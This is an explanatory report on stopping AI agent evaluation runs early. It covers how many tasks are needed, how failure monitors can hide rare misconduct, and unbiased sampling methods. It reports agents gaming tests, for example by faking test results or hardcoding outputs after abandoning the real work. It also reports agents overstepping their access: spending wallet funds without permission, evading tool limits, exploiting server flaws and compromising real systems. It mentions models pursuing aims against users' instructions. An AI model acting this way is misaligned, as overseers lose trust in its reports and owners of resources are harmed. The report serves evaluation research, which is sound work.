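The best evidence on ordinary agent benchmarks comes from *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026). Huang replayed published results in random order to find how many tasks an evaluator would need before a comparison of two agents usually gave the same verdict as the full benchmark. Huang allowed at most 5% of verdicts in either direction to be wrong and at most 25% of comparisons to remain undecided, and required the tasks to include every main group, such as each software project.

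When any lead counted as a win, 15% of the tasks were enough to compare agents on AppWorld and 25% on tau-bench, a benchmark of conversations with customers. SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough, mainly because too many comparisons were still undecided. Lite needed fewer tasks when an agent had to lead by 5 or 10 points to win.

Huang's replay isn't a formal stopping rule, and its error rates describe past leaderboards. Still, it fits the general pattern that sequential methods save a lot when one model is far ahead but may need almost the whole benchmark to compare models with similar scores. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, also describes this pattern.

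## Does early stopping hide rare dangerous behaviour?

Early stopping can hide rare dangerous behaviour. Agents that get stuck sometimes cheat or break a rule to get past the obstacle, so a monitor that stops runs when the agent looks stuck may remove many of the runs that an evaluator most wants to see. Early stopping reduces the compute needed to find each case of rare misconduct only if the share of compute it saves is larger than the share of misbehaving runs it ends before the misconduct. Agents often cheat late in a run, and more often on hard tasks, so the share of misbehaving runs lost could be large. The main studies of cheating agents did not measure it.

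### Why the stopped runs are not a random sample

Besides measuring an agent's success rate, evaluators may look for things it should never do, such as using someone else's account or deleting files it wasn't asked to touch. One common kind of misconduct is reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Other kinds can be so rare that an evaluator needs thousands of runs to see one case.

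Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10 of 10,000 runs. It gets stuck in 2,000 runs, and these include 8 of the 10 cases, because an agent that has run out of permitted options may start trying others. A monitor stops 1,500 of the 2,000 stuck runs before any misbehaviour occurs. The evaluator then misses 6 of the 10 cases on average, although the monitor stops only 15% of all runs. If 15% of runs were stopped at random, the evaluator would miss at most 1.5 cases on average.

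Limiting the false-abort rate doesn't prevent early stopping from hiding misconduct, because the limit only protects runs that would have succeeded. A run that contains misconduct may well fail even if it isn't stopped.

### What it costs to find one case

Let $p$ be the share of complete runs that contain the behaviour, and $c$ the average cost of a complete run. An evaluator who lets every run finish pays $c/p$ on average for each case. Now let $s$ be the share of compute that stopping saves, after subtracting the monitor's own cost, and let $h$ be the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor ends before the behaviour appears. A run then costs $(1-s)c$ on average, and a share $(1-h)p$ of runs show the behaviour. The cost per case becomes

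$$\frac{(1-s)\,c}{(1-h)\,p},$$

so stopping multiplies the cost by $(1-s)/(1-h)$. This is below 1 only if $s>h$.

| Misbehaving runs cut before the behaviour ($h$) | Cost per case if $s$ = 25% | Cost per case if $s$ = 50% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.83 times | 0.56 times |
| 25% | 1.00 times | 0.67 times |
| 60% | 1.88 times | 1.25 times |
| 90% | 7.50 times | 5.00 times |

For a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 1,000 runs, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case takes 2,995 complete runs. With early stopping and $h$ = 60%, as in the example above, the behaviour appears in only 1 of 2,500 runs, so a 95% chance takes about 7,490 runs. If stopping saves 25% of the compute, those runs use as much compute as about 5,620 complete ones, or 1.9 times the original search. With only enough compute for 2,995 complete runs, an evaluator could do about 3,990 runs with early stopping, which would give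 an 80% chance of seeing a case instead of 95%.

Early stopping also makes it easy to misread a search that finds nothing. After 2,995 complete runs without a case, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs. After 2,995 shortened runs without a case, the evaluator can say this only about cases that the monitor leaves visible. If early stopping hides $h$ = 60% of cases, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 400.

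(If the developer also uses the monitor in deployment, those runs really will end early, and the lower rate is the correct one for that system. It is wrong for anyone who runs the agent without the monitor.)

For the monitors described so far, $s$ is fairly small. FailFast saved 20.4% of Qwen3.6-27B's tokens at its 5% target, so it would use fewer tokens per case of misconduct found only if $h$ were below 20.4%. At that setting, it stopped 30.5% of the runs that would have failed. If it stopped the same share of misbehaving runs, $h$ would reach 20.4% when about two thirds of those stops came before the misconduct.

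### How late reward hacking comes

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) give the most direct data on when reward hacking occurs. They collected 456 complete runs from three agent benchmarks, had three annotators independently review each one, and found 419 separate episodes of reward hacking across 314 runs (69%). The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came 76% of the way through. The agents usually did legitimate work first.

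Zheng and colleagues selected the 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones and included some in which people had deliberately elicited the exploit, so the 69% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. The selection could also affect the timing, because an agent asked to find an exploit has less reason to try honest work first. Unprompted hacking may therefore come even later than these medians.

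The medians allow a rough estimate of $h$. Suppose all runs are equally long, the scaffold resends the full history at every step, and a monitor stops 30% of runs, each at 60% of its length. The monitor then avoids $1-0.6^2$ = 64% of the input tokens in each stopped run, or 19% of the total. About half of the hacking runs it stops have not yet reached their first attempt, so $h$ is about half the share of hacking runs that it stops. If it stops 30% of them, the same share as for all runs, $h$ is 15% and finding each case takes about 5% fewer input tokens. If it stops 60% of them, $h$ is 30% and finding each case takes about 15% more. Stopping early reduces the tokens needed per case only if the monitor stops less than about 38% of the hacking runs.

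Knowing that hacking happens late in a run isn't enough to tell whether early stopping hides it, because the late steps also use the most compute. The answer depends mostly on whether the monitor stops hacking runs more often than other runs.

### Hard tasks attract both hacking and stopping

There is some reason to think that early stopping would hide rare dangerous behaviour. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted opportunities to cheat in text games, such as a file containing the answer, so that a program could detect every use of them. They tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. For most models and games, the share of runs in which the model cheated rose steadily with difficulty.

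Srinivasan and colleagues found that failure monitors also tend to stop more runs on hard tasks. Such a monitor could therefore remove a disproportionate share of the hacking without detecting the hacking itself. Abandoning a task after five failures in a row could have the same effect, since this rule removes further runs of the hardest tasks.

Stating high stakes in the prompt had much less effect on hacking than difficulty did. When Roth and colleagues told some agents that they would be replaced if they lost, the rate of hacking barely changed, and the Claude and Gemini models hacked somewhat less. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it in all five models but didn't eliminate it.

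In another experiment, agents played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones. Three models did this 20 times each, and the other two never hacked in this setting. The first hack often came only after several games, some won and some lost, and the model almost always hacked again afterwards. An evaluator who stopped after two or three games would therefore have missed many of the agents that cheated, but one who stopped after the first hack would have lost little information. Roth and colleagues warn that an agent may sometimes open the answer file out of curiosity, though the repetition suggests most of the hacking was deliberate.

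### Very long tasks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 programming projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold attempted each project five times, for 1,300 runs averaging 27.2 million tokens each. Evaluators have a strong incentive to stop such runs early, because a single run can cost hundreds of dollars and no agent solved more than 30% of the tasks.

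A language model reviewed the complete record of every run. In 179 runs (13.8%), the agent took at least one step towards cheating, and in 132 (10.2%) it submitted work that included a deliberate attempt to bypass the tests. The benchmark's defences caught all 132, which scored zero. These counts are lower bounds because the review could miss cheating that left no trace.

Since every submitted hack counted as a failure, a monitor trained on final scores would learn to stop those runs along with the ordinary failures. A more accurate monitor can therefore hide more hacks. A perfect predictor of failure that acted at the first step would save nearly all the compute used on failed runs and leave the success rate unchanged, but it would also remove all 132 hacks, so $h$ would be 100% for submitted hacks.

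Several agents turned to cheating after giving up on the real task. One had to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for managing software on many computers. After about 25 steps, it concluded that doing the job honestly was infeasible and began working out how to fake the test results. Another, which was building a compiler, gave up on part of the language at around step 513 and switched to producing the outputs that the visible tests expected. A third did a lot of honest work on an interpreter before it planned how to get around the tests at step 1,505.

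Desai and colleagues also found long streaks of identical tool calls, including one of 877 in a row. In the Claude Code scaffold, the success rate fell from 41.9% in runs with the shortest streaks to 3.2% in runs with the longest. A rule that stopped long streaks would lose few successes there, so it would look excellent by the usual measures. Desai and colleagues don't report how often hacking followed such a streak, which one would need to know to estimate the rule's $h$.

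How much any of this matters depends on the model. GPT-5.5 submitted a hack in 26% of its runs, so ten complete runs give a 95% chance of seeing one. With $h$ = 60% it would take 28, which is still feasible. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 1 of 200 runs. If its true rate is 0.5%, the same search takes 598 complete runs, or 1,497 with $h$ = 60%. (One case in 200 is weak evidence about the rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%.)

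### Larger programs

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured hacking indirectly. Agents built 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel, and could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The gap between the two scores shows how much the visible tests overstated a program's quality.

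The gap grew with the size of the task. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size explained only part of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.21). Giving agents more steps didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

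These results are weaker evidence about misconduct than the others, since most of the gap came from features that didn't work together and deliberate exploits were rare. But one of the exploits shows what an early stop can miss. An agent first wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later program in the same search only looked up stored answers, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it because of its higher visible score. An evaluator who had stopped after the first program would have recorded a real compiler with mediocre scores and missed the exploit.

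### Agents that worked around an obstacle

Companies have reported similar behaviour outside such benchmarks. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes an incident on 26 June, when an internal OpenAI model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app. To test the app, the model needed tokens for a practice network. When it could not get free ones, it paid the fees from a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had little real value, but the model had no authority to collect or spend them.

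If a monitor had stopped this run after the failed attempts to get tokens, the record would show only that the agent couldn't finish a routine job, not that it was willing to spend funds that weren't its own.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups its cases into four categories. Claude got around token or fee requirements to reach data, evaded the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

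These reports show that agents sometimes break a rule when they meet an obstacle, but not how often, because they describe the cases that somebody noticed and leave out the blocked agents that gave up.

Incident reports show the value of complete records. OpenAI began publishing them under a new disclosure framework in September, as Forlini describes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026). A month later it disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but had not discovered or disclosed until months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 records after its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

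*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue that scores incidents for overreach and deception, includes no case in which an agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. Reviewers can therefore find a lot in the logs later, even if nobody knew what to look for during the run. But when a run is stopped early, they can't see what the agent would have done in the remaining steps.

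### When stopping helps the search

Some misconduct is unrelated to whether an agent is stuck. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes models that pursue an aim of their own against the user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. There is no obvious reason a failure monitor would stop such runs more often than others. An agent may also cause harm while making progress on its assignment. In its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that the models never deviated from trying to solve the exercise they had been given, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task.

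Misconduct can also come too early for a monitor to prevent. Desai and colleagues found that runs with attempted exploits used only 0.05 to 0.45 times as many tokens as honest runs of the same task. If token use grows with the square of the number of steps, these runs took roughly 22% to 67% as many steps. If an honest run takes 200 steps, the shortest of them would take about 45, and an exploit attempted 60% of the way through would come at step 27. FailFast never stops a run before step 20 and often waits much longer, so it would probably fail to stop many such runs in time. The hacks that Zheng and colleagues found late in a run may therefore have come after relatively few steps.

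In cases like these, $h$ is small and the evaluator can use the saved compute for more runs. With $h$ = 10% and $s$ = 25%, finding each case takes 17% less compute, and the evaluator can also cover more tasks. Reviewers can still read the prefix of a stopped run. Zheng and colleagues found that agents often began looking around for weaknesses well before the first attempt, although looking around can also be innocent.

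The evidence so far suggests that $h$ is lower for misconduct that comes from the agent's own aims than for misconduct that follows a dead end. An evaluator looking for both kinds can't assume a single value of $h$.

### Harm after a predicted success

A monitor can also hide misconduct by stopping runs that are going well. EarlyEval stopped 20.4% of runs on SWE-bench Verified because it predicted success. Suppose it stops a run at step 23, right after the agent makes the correct edit, and that at step 40 the agent would have deleted a folder after mistaking its contents for leftovers from its own tests. The patch would still have passed, so the prediction was right, but the evaluator never learns that the agent would have deleted the folder.

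Runs stopped early as predicted successes also skip any end-of-run checks for cheating. On SWE-Marathon, those checks are why all 132 submitted hacks scored zero. A monitor that relies on signs of progress, such as a falling number of failed tests, could easily mistake a hack for a success. The program that looked up stored answers would have seemed nearly finished by that measure.

An evaluator can avoid this loss by letting the monitor stop only the runs it predicts will fail. On SWE-bench Verified, that would eliminate more than half of EarlyEval's early stops.

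### Late successes in tests of dangerous abilities

Some evaluations test whether an agent can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer system. In these evaluations, the evaluator is looking for successes, so $h$ is the false-abort rate on the dangerous tasks. Even when the overall rate is low, early stopping can hide important successes, because the rate can be much higher on the hardest tasks, where a few successes may be the first sign of a new ability.

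Suppose an agent succeeds at a hacking task in 2% of runs, and half of those successes come after a long series of failed attempts, during which the monitor would have stopped the run. The chance of seeing at least one success is 64% in 50 complete runs and 39% in 50 runs with early stopping. If early stopping saves 25% of the compute, the same compute allows 67 such runs, but this raises the chance only to 49%. An evaluator who sees no success may then report that the agent lacks the ability.

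An agent could plausibly recover after a long failure and complete a dangerous task, since AISI found that agents can complete much longer hacking tasks when they have a larger token budget. But that result doesn't show that agents recover after long failures, or how many late successes a monitor would have stopped. AgentStop, StopLoss, FailFast and EarlyEval didn't test their monitors on a benchmark designed to measure dangerous abilities.

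### How to measure what a monitor hides

None of the four studies of reward hacking measured $h$. Zheng, Roth, Desai, Zhao and their colleagues recorded hacking but didn't test which runs a failure monitor would have stopped. The monitors' developers counted lost successes and caught failures, but not misconduct in the runs the monitors would have stopped.

The measurement would not be difficult for common kinds of misconduct. An evaluator could replay a monitor on complete runs in which reviewers have marked the first attempt to cheat. The share of these runs that the monitor would have stopped before the attempt is $h$. Replaying the monitor on all runs, including the honest ones, gives $s$. Desai and colleagues have released their runs, and if the runs were independent, the 179 with an attempt would be enough to estimate an $h$ near 50% to within about 7 points.

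An evaluator could also use the 314 hacking runs in BenchShield to estimate $h$, but not $s$, because the full set of 456 runs isn't representative of ordinary runs. In live testing, an evaluator could instead let a random sample of the runs marked for early stopping continue.

It is harder to estimate $h$ for rarer behaviour. An evaluator needs about 100,000 complete runs to collect 100 examples of something that happens once in 1,000 runs. Evaluators would probably have to use an estimate of $h$ from reward hacking instead, even though the rarer behaviour may have different causes and occur at a different point in the run.

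## How can runs be stopped early without biasing the estimate?

An evaluator can stop most of the runs that a monitor predicts will fail and still get an unbiased success rate by letting a random few finish and giving them extra weight. This makes the estimate noisier, so even a monitor as accurate as EarlyEval improves precision by only a few percent for the same compute. For rare dangerous behaviour, an evaluator can also copy the partial runs that look most dangerous and drop some of the others. The main tests of this method used short generated texts, and agents pose additional problems.

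### What certain stopping destroys

Suppose a monitor stops 72 of 500 runs, and 323 of the other 428 succeed. The agent's success rate is 64.6% if all 72 stopped runs would have failed, and 79.0% if all of them would have succeeded. The records are identical in both cases, so no formula can recover the true rate from them. More runs don't help, because the monitor stops the same kinds of run every time.

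The evaluator can give each run that would otherwise be stopped a known chance of continuing to the end. Some runs of every kind then finish, and the evaluator can use them to estimate how the stopped runs would have ended. Another option is to stop all such runs and assume that the new agent would have succeeded in them as often as older agents did in similar runs. However, the evaluator can't test this assumption using the new agent's records alone, and it is wrong if the new agent is better at recovering from trouble.

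### Random continuation

When the monitor condemns a run, the evaluator lets it continue with probability $\pi$ (a chosen number here, not 3.14). Let $Y$ be the result of the complete run, 1 for success and 0 for failure. The evaluator records:

- $Y$ if the monitor never condemns the run
- $Y/\pi$ if the monitor condemns the run and it continues
- 0 if the monitor condemns the run and it stops

With $\pi$ = 25%, each success among the continued runs counts as four, standing in for itself and three similar runs that stopped. For any condemned run, the average over the random draw is

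$$\pi\cdot\frac{Y}{\pi}+(1-\pi)\cdot 0=Y.$$

The recorded value is therefore right on average for every run, and so is the average over all runs, no matter how bad the monitor is. Physicists use the same method, called Russian roulette, to simulate neutrons passing through a shield. They drop most of the particles that are unlikely to get through and give the survivors more weight.

The random draw that decides whether a run continues after an alarm must not depend on anything that helps predict the result, and a continued run must keep its normal limits. If the evaluator draws again at each of three alarms, with a 50% chance of continuing each time ($\pi$ = 50%), a run survives all three with probability 12.5%, and its weight has to be 8. It is simpler to draw once, at the first alarm, and ignore the monitor after that.

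The method corrects averages but can't recover the result an individual stopped run would have had. It can also be used to estimate pass@k. The evaluator subtracts each of the $k$ recorded values from 1, multiplies the differences together, and subtracts the product from 1. This estimate is right on average because the runs are independent, but it is very noisy.

### The price in variance

Let $\theta$ be the true success rate, $a$ the share of runs that the monitor condemns, and $r$ the success rate those runs would have had. Let $Z$ be the recorded value. A success in an uncondemned run adds 1 to the sum of squares. A success in a condemned run adds $1/\pi^2$ with probability $\pi$, or $1/\pi$ on average. So

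$$E[Z^2]=(\theta-ar)+\frac{ar}{\pi},$$

and subtracting $\theta^2$ gives

$$\text{Var}(Z)=\theta(1-\theta)+ar\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right).$$

The first term is the ordinary variance of a complete run, and the second is the variance added by stopping. EarlyEval's failure predictions on SWE-bench Verified provide realistic values, $a$ = 14.4% and $r$ = 3.3%. We also assume that the agent succeeds 65% of the time and that stopping every run predicted to fail would save 15.6% of the steps. The last column of the table shows the variance if the evaluator uses the saved steps for more runs, relative to the variance with complete runs only.

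| Chance of continuing ($\pi$) | Added variance per run | Steps saved | Variance for the same number of steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 19% | 14% | +2% |
| 25% | 6% | 12% | −6% |
| 50% | 2% | 8% | −6% |

Continuing only a tenth of the runs flagged for stopping saves the most steps but gives a slightly worse estimate for the compute used. Continuing about a third is best and lowers the variance by 7%.

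Even this is optimistic for a fixed benchmark, because the ordinary variance above includes differences in difficulty between tasks, which don't matter to an evaluator who only wants the success rate on those 500 tasks. With the 1.5-point standard deviation per pass that Bjarnason and colleagues' data suggest, $\pi$ = 25% adds 13% to the variance, and the best $\pi$, about one half, gains only 4%. Savings in money could be larger, because late steps cost more.

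On a small budget, certain stopping can be just as accurate. Recording every condemned run as a failure lowers the score by $ar$, or 0.48 points. Random continuation with $\pi$ = 25% removes this error but adds random error of about 0.53 points in a pass over 500 tasks. The two are equal when the number of runs is

$$\frac{1/\pi-1}{ar}\approx 630.$$

After ten passes, the added random error is down to 0.17 points, while the error from certain stopping is still 0.48.

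The case for random continuation is stronger when the evaluator doesn't know $r$, as is usual with a new agent. In the earlier example, the agent recovers in 30% of its condemned runs, and stopping all of them lowered its measured success rate by 6 points. With $\pi$ = 25%, about 25 of the 100 condemned runs in a pass over 500 tasks would continue, and 7 or 8 of them would succeed, compared with only one for an older agent that recovers 4% of the time. The evaluator would notice from the extra successes that the monitor was wrong and could raise $\pi$ for later runs, as long as each run's weight uses the $\pi$ that applied to it.

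If successes are rare among the runs flagged for stopping, none of the continued runs may succeed in a single pass. With EarlyEval's figures, 18 of 72 flagged runs continue, and in about 55% of passes all 18 fail, which gives the same estimate as stopping every flagged run. Even then, 18 failures out of 18 limit the success rate of flagged runs to about 15%, with 95% confidence, so the estimate can be too low by at most about 2.2 points. Without the continued runs, the only limit that needs no assumptions is 14.4 points.

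### Correcting the monitor's predictions

Recording 0 for a stopped run wastes what the monitor knows. The evaluator can instead record the monitor's predicted chance of success, $g$, and use the continued runs to correct it. A stopped run then counts as $g$ and a continued one as

$$g+\frac{Y-g}{\pi}.$$

The average over the random draw is $g+(Y-g)=Y$, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are bad. The evaluator only has to fix $g$ before seeing how the continued run ends.

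For a run with a predicted success rate of 94% and $\pi$ = 25%, the evaluator records 0.94 if the run stops, 1.18 if it continues and succeeds, and −2.82 if it continues and fails. The negative value cancels the credit given to similar runs that stopped, though it looks absurd for a single run.

The added variance is now

$$a\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)E[(Y-g)^2],$$

where the average is over condemned runs, so it depends on how far off the predictions are. If $g$ equals $r$ for every condemned run, the average squared error is $r(1-r)$ instead of $r$. For EarlyEval's predicted failures, this is a change from 3.3% to 3.2%, which is hardly worth the trouble.

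The correction is essential for predicted successes. EarlyEval stopped 20.4% of runs as successes, and 93.9% of those predictions were correct. With $\pi$ = 25%, recording 0 for these stopped runs would add two and a half times the ordinary variance of a complete run. Setting $g$ = 93.9% reduces the added variance to 15% of the ordinary variance. Stopping both predicted successes and predicted failures then adds about 21% in total and saves about 25% of input tokens, three quarters of what EarlyEval saves. For the same number of input tokens, the variance is about 8% lower than with complete runs.

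The chance of continuing doesn't have to be the same for every run. For a given budget, the variance is lowest when $\pi$ is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{expected squared error of the prediction}}{\text{cost of the remaining steps}}}.$$

A run flagged for stopping that has a 10% chance of success should therefore continue about three times as often as one with a 1% chance, if their remaining steps use the same amount of compute. The monitor may be wrong about a new agent, so it is sensible to set a lower limit on $\pi$, the probability that a flagged run continues. A limit of 10%, for example, keeps every weight at 10 or less.

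### Precog-RM: predictions as rewards

Developers also stop runs early during training, where a run's result serves as its reward. In the training method GRPO, a model attempts the same task many times, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Precog-RM, the predictor in *Divergent Paths* (October 2026), ends an attempt once it predicts the result with high confidence, and training uses the predicted result as the reward.

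A fixed text encoder turns each action and each reply from the environment into a list of numbers, and a small neural network turns the whole prefix into a single point. Completed attempts at the same task supply two reference points, the average of the successes and the average of the failures. If a new attempt is at distance $d_S$ from the first and $d_F$ from the second, its predicted chance of success is

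$$\frac{e^{-d_S}}{e^{-d_S}+e^{-d_F}}.$$

With a threshold of 80%, the attempt ends when this figure rises above 80% or falls below 20%.

Precog-RM compares attempts at the same task, so it has to detect more than the task's difficulty. On complete customer-service runs, its AUC among attempts at the same task was above 0.92. Partial runs were harder to judge. With a 90% confidence threshold, it stopped 45% of them and saved 20% of the steps, but its predictions were correct for only 84% of the runs it stopped, so it was somewhat overconfident.

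The training experiment used Qwen3-8B on the retail tasks of a customer-service benchmark, with 16 attempts per task in each group. In some versions, four of the 16 always ran to the end. These were simply the first four, so their selection was by position and not at random. Position should be unrelated to the result, because the attempts are independent runs by the same model. (If "first" meant the first to finish, short attempts would be overrepresented.)

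More importantly, *Divergent Paths* uses no correction, unlike random continuation. It trains on the true rewards of the four attempts alongside the predicted rewards of the attempts that stopped early. An evaluator could also record Precog-RM's predictions for the four and use their average error to correct the group's score.

The table shows the results after training, averaged over three training runs. Before training, the model's success rate was 20.8%.

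| Labeled attempts come from | Threshold | Attempts that always finish | Compute saved | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No early stopping | – | 16 of 16 | – | 35.0% |
| Current training run | 80% | 4 of 16 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Current training run | 70% | 4 of 16 | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| Current training run | 70% | none | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Current training run | 65% | none | 43.0% | 30.8% |
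| Another model, in advance | 80% | none | 47.3% | 31.9% |
| Another model, in advance | 70% | none | 63.0% | 28.3% |

The version that saved 47.3% of the compute let any attempt stop early and kept 78% of the improvement from ordinary training. At the 70% threshold, requiring four attempts to finish had no visible benefit, but the success rate varied by 3 to 6 points between training runs, which could have hidden a modest benefit.

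In a replay on completed attempts, Precog-RM's predicted rewards at the 80% threshold understated a group's average reward by 4 points overall, and the error for a single group was typically 16 to 18 points. Training can tolerate part of this error because GRPO subtracts the group's average, which cancels any error shared by all 16 attempts. The shared error would still bias an estimate of the success rate.

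### Why rare behaviour is harder

Random continuation also gives an unbiased estimate of how often an agent misbehaves, but the estimate can be very noisy. As before, let $s$ be the share of compute that stopping every condemned run would save, and $h$ the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor condemns before the misconduct. For rare behaviour, the compute needed for a given precision, relative to complete runs, is

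$$\bigl(1-s(1-\pi)\bigr)\left(1+h\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)\right).$$

With $s$ = 25%, $h$ = 60% and $\pi$ = 25%, this is about 2.3, so the evaluator would do better to let every run finish. Setting $\pi$ below 100% can help only if $s>h$, the same condition that applies to finding cases when marked runs are always stopped. Random continuation removes the bias, but a monitor that marks dangerous runs for stopping is still not a good tool for finding them.

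The evaluator could always continue a run that the monitor would stop if it shows signs of danger, such as an attempt to read the hidden tests. Suppose this rule continues five sixths of the misbehaving runs that stopping would have hidden, and gives up 5% of the compute savings. Then $h$ falls to 10% and $s$ to about 24%, and continuing half of the remaining runs that the monitor would stop takes 3% less compute than complete runs.

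Another method uses extra compute on the dangerous prefixes. Physicists call this splitting, and often combine it with Russian roulette. If the evaluator makes four copies of a prefix and gives each a quarter of the original's weight, the behaviour has four chances to appear and the estimate stays unbiased.

### Weighted Ensemble sampling

Weighted Ensemble sampling combines copying and random discarding. Researchers first used it in the 1990s to simulate proteins binding to each other. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply it to generated text. The method works as follows:

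1. Start $N$ empty responses, each with weight $1/N$.
2. Let the ordinary model extend each response to the next checkpoint, for example by four tokens. The weights stay the same.
3. Sort the prefixes into bins, so that prefixes with similar chances of ending in the behaviour share a bin.
4. Divide the $N$ places among the occupied bins, with at least one place each. Liu and colleagues give every occupied bin about the same number.
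5. Fill a bin's $n$ places by drawing from its prefixes at random, with replacement. A prefix's chance in each draw is its share of the bin's total weight $W$. Each prefix drawn gets the new weight $W/n$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the last checkpoint, then let every response finish. The estimate is the total weight of the responses that show the behaviour.

Suppose six of eight prefixes look harmless and two look dangerous, and each prefix has weight 1/8. The harmless bin has a total weight of 6/8 and the dangerous bin 2/8, and each bin gets four places. At least two of the harmless prefixes are dropped, and copies of the dangerous ones fill four places. Each harmless place weighs 3/16 and each dangerous one 1/16, so the total is still 1. If two of the dangerous responses end in the behaviour and none of the harmless ones do, the estimate is 2/16, or 12.5%.

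To prove this is unbiased, let $\psi_i$ be the true chance that prefix $i$ ends in the behaviour, and let $w_i$ be its weight. Nobody knows $\psi_i$, but the proof uses only the sum $S=\sum w_i\psi_i$. At the start, every prefix is empty, so $S$ equals the probability $p$ the evaluator wants to estimate. At the end, every $\psi_i$ is 0 or 1, so $S$ equals the estimate. It remains to show that no step changes $S$ on average.

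Extending a prefix with the ordinary model can raise or lower its chance of ending in the behaviour, but the average over all possible extensions is the chance it had before. Redrawing a bin also preserves its average contribution, since

$$n\times\frac{W}{n}\sum_i\frac{w_i}{W}\,\psi_i=\sum_i w_i\psi_i.$$

The proof holds for any number of responses and any rule for forming bins, provided the rule uses only what has happened so far. Poorly chosen bins make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

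### What Weighted Ensemble gained

In one test, a model with 33 million parameters continued children's stories by 20 tokens, and a classifier scored how toxic each continuation was. For one prompt, about 1.24 in 100,000 ordinary continuations passed the toxicity threshold. Liu and colleagues compared several ways of forming bins, with 14,336 responses per run of the method. The gain in the table is the number of ordinary samples needed to match the precision of one Weighted Ensemble sample.

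| How the bins were formed | Gain | Runs that found no case |
|---|---:|---:|
| By the model's activations, then by toxicity | 2.16 | 2.9% |
| By toxicity throughout | 0.38 | 5.9% |
| At random | 0.18 | 91.2% |

All three versions are unbiased. The best one halved the number of samples needed, but the other two were worse than ordinary sampling. Toxicity alone works badly because the first few tokens of a toxic story usually look harmless. The model's activations, grouped into 12 clusters, contained earlier signs of how the text would continue.

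Even the best version gave imprecise estimates, with a standard deviation of 2.0 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability it was estimating. Liu and colleagues also report an effective sample size of about 750 toxic responses, but this overstates the precision, since 750 independent cases would have given an error of around 4%. The measure ignores that many of the responses shared the same few prefixes, so an evaluator should judge precision by repeating the whole procedure. The method's main advantage over ordinary sampling was that it nearly always found a toxic story, while an ordinary sample of the same size would contain none about 84% of the time.

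A second test measured how often Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to forbidden requests. With 1,024 responses per run, Weighted Ensemble's average estimate was 14% to 26% away from the reference value in three categories, closer than two methods that train an altered generator. It is less clear that it beat ordinary sampling. If the published spreads are standard deviations, as in the story test, the gains over ordinary sampling were about 0.9, 0.6 and 5, with the largest for the rarest behaviour, which had a rate of 0.25%. Each figure comes from only five repetitions, so none is reliable.

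The ordinary model writes all the text, so an evaluator can later change the definition of the behaviour and recalculate the estimate from the stored responses. Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling. At the lowest threshold, the estimates from the two trained generators were off by about 60%, while those from Weighted Ensemble with activation-based bins were off by 1% to 2%. Recalculating in this way would be useful for agents, whose misconduct often takes forms that nobody listed in advance.

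### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Another method, adaptive multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a sample has to pass five levels to count as a case, and a tenth of those that reach each level pass it, the probability is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

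1. Score a population of samples by how close they are to the rare event.
2. Set the next level from the scores, so that a chosen share of the samples passes it.
3. Discard the samples below the level, and replace them with copies of those above it.
4. Change the copies slightly at random, keeping them above the level, so that they don't stay identical.
5. Repeat until the samples reach the event, and multiply the shares that passed.

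*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related method called subset simulation. Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within 10% takes about 10 million ordinary samples, but by the paper's calculation, subset simulation needs only about 100,000, split into five levels of 20,000. The levels depend on the same samples that the method counts, which introduces a small bias that shrinks as the number of samples grows.

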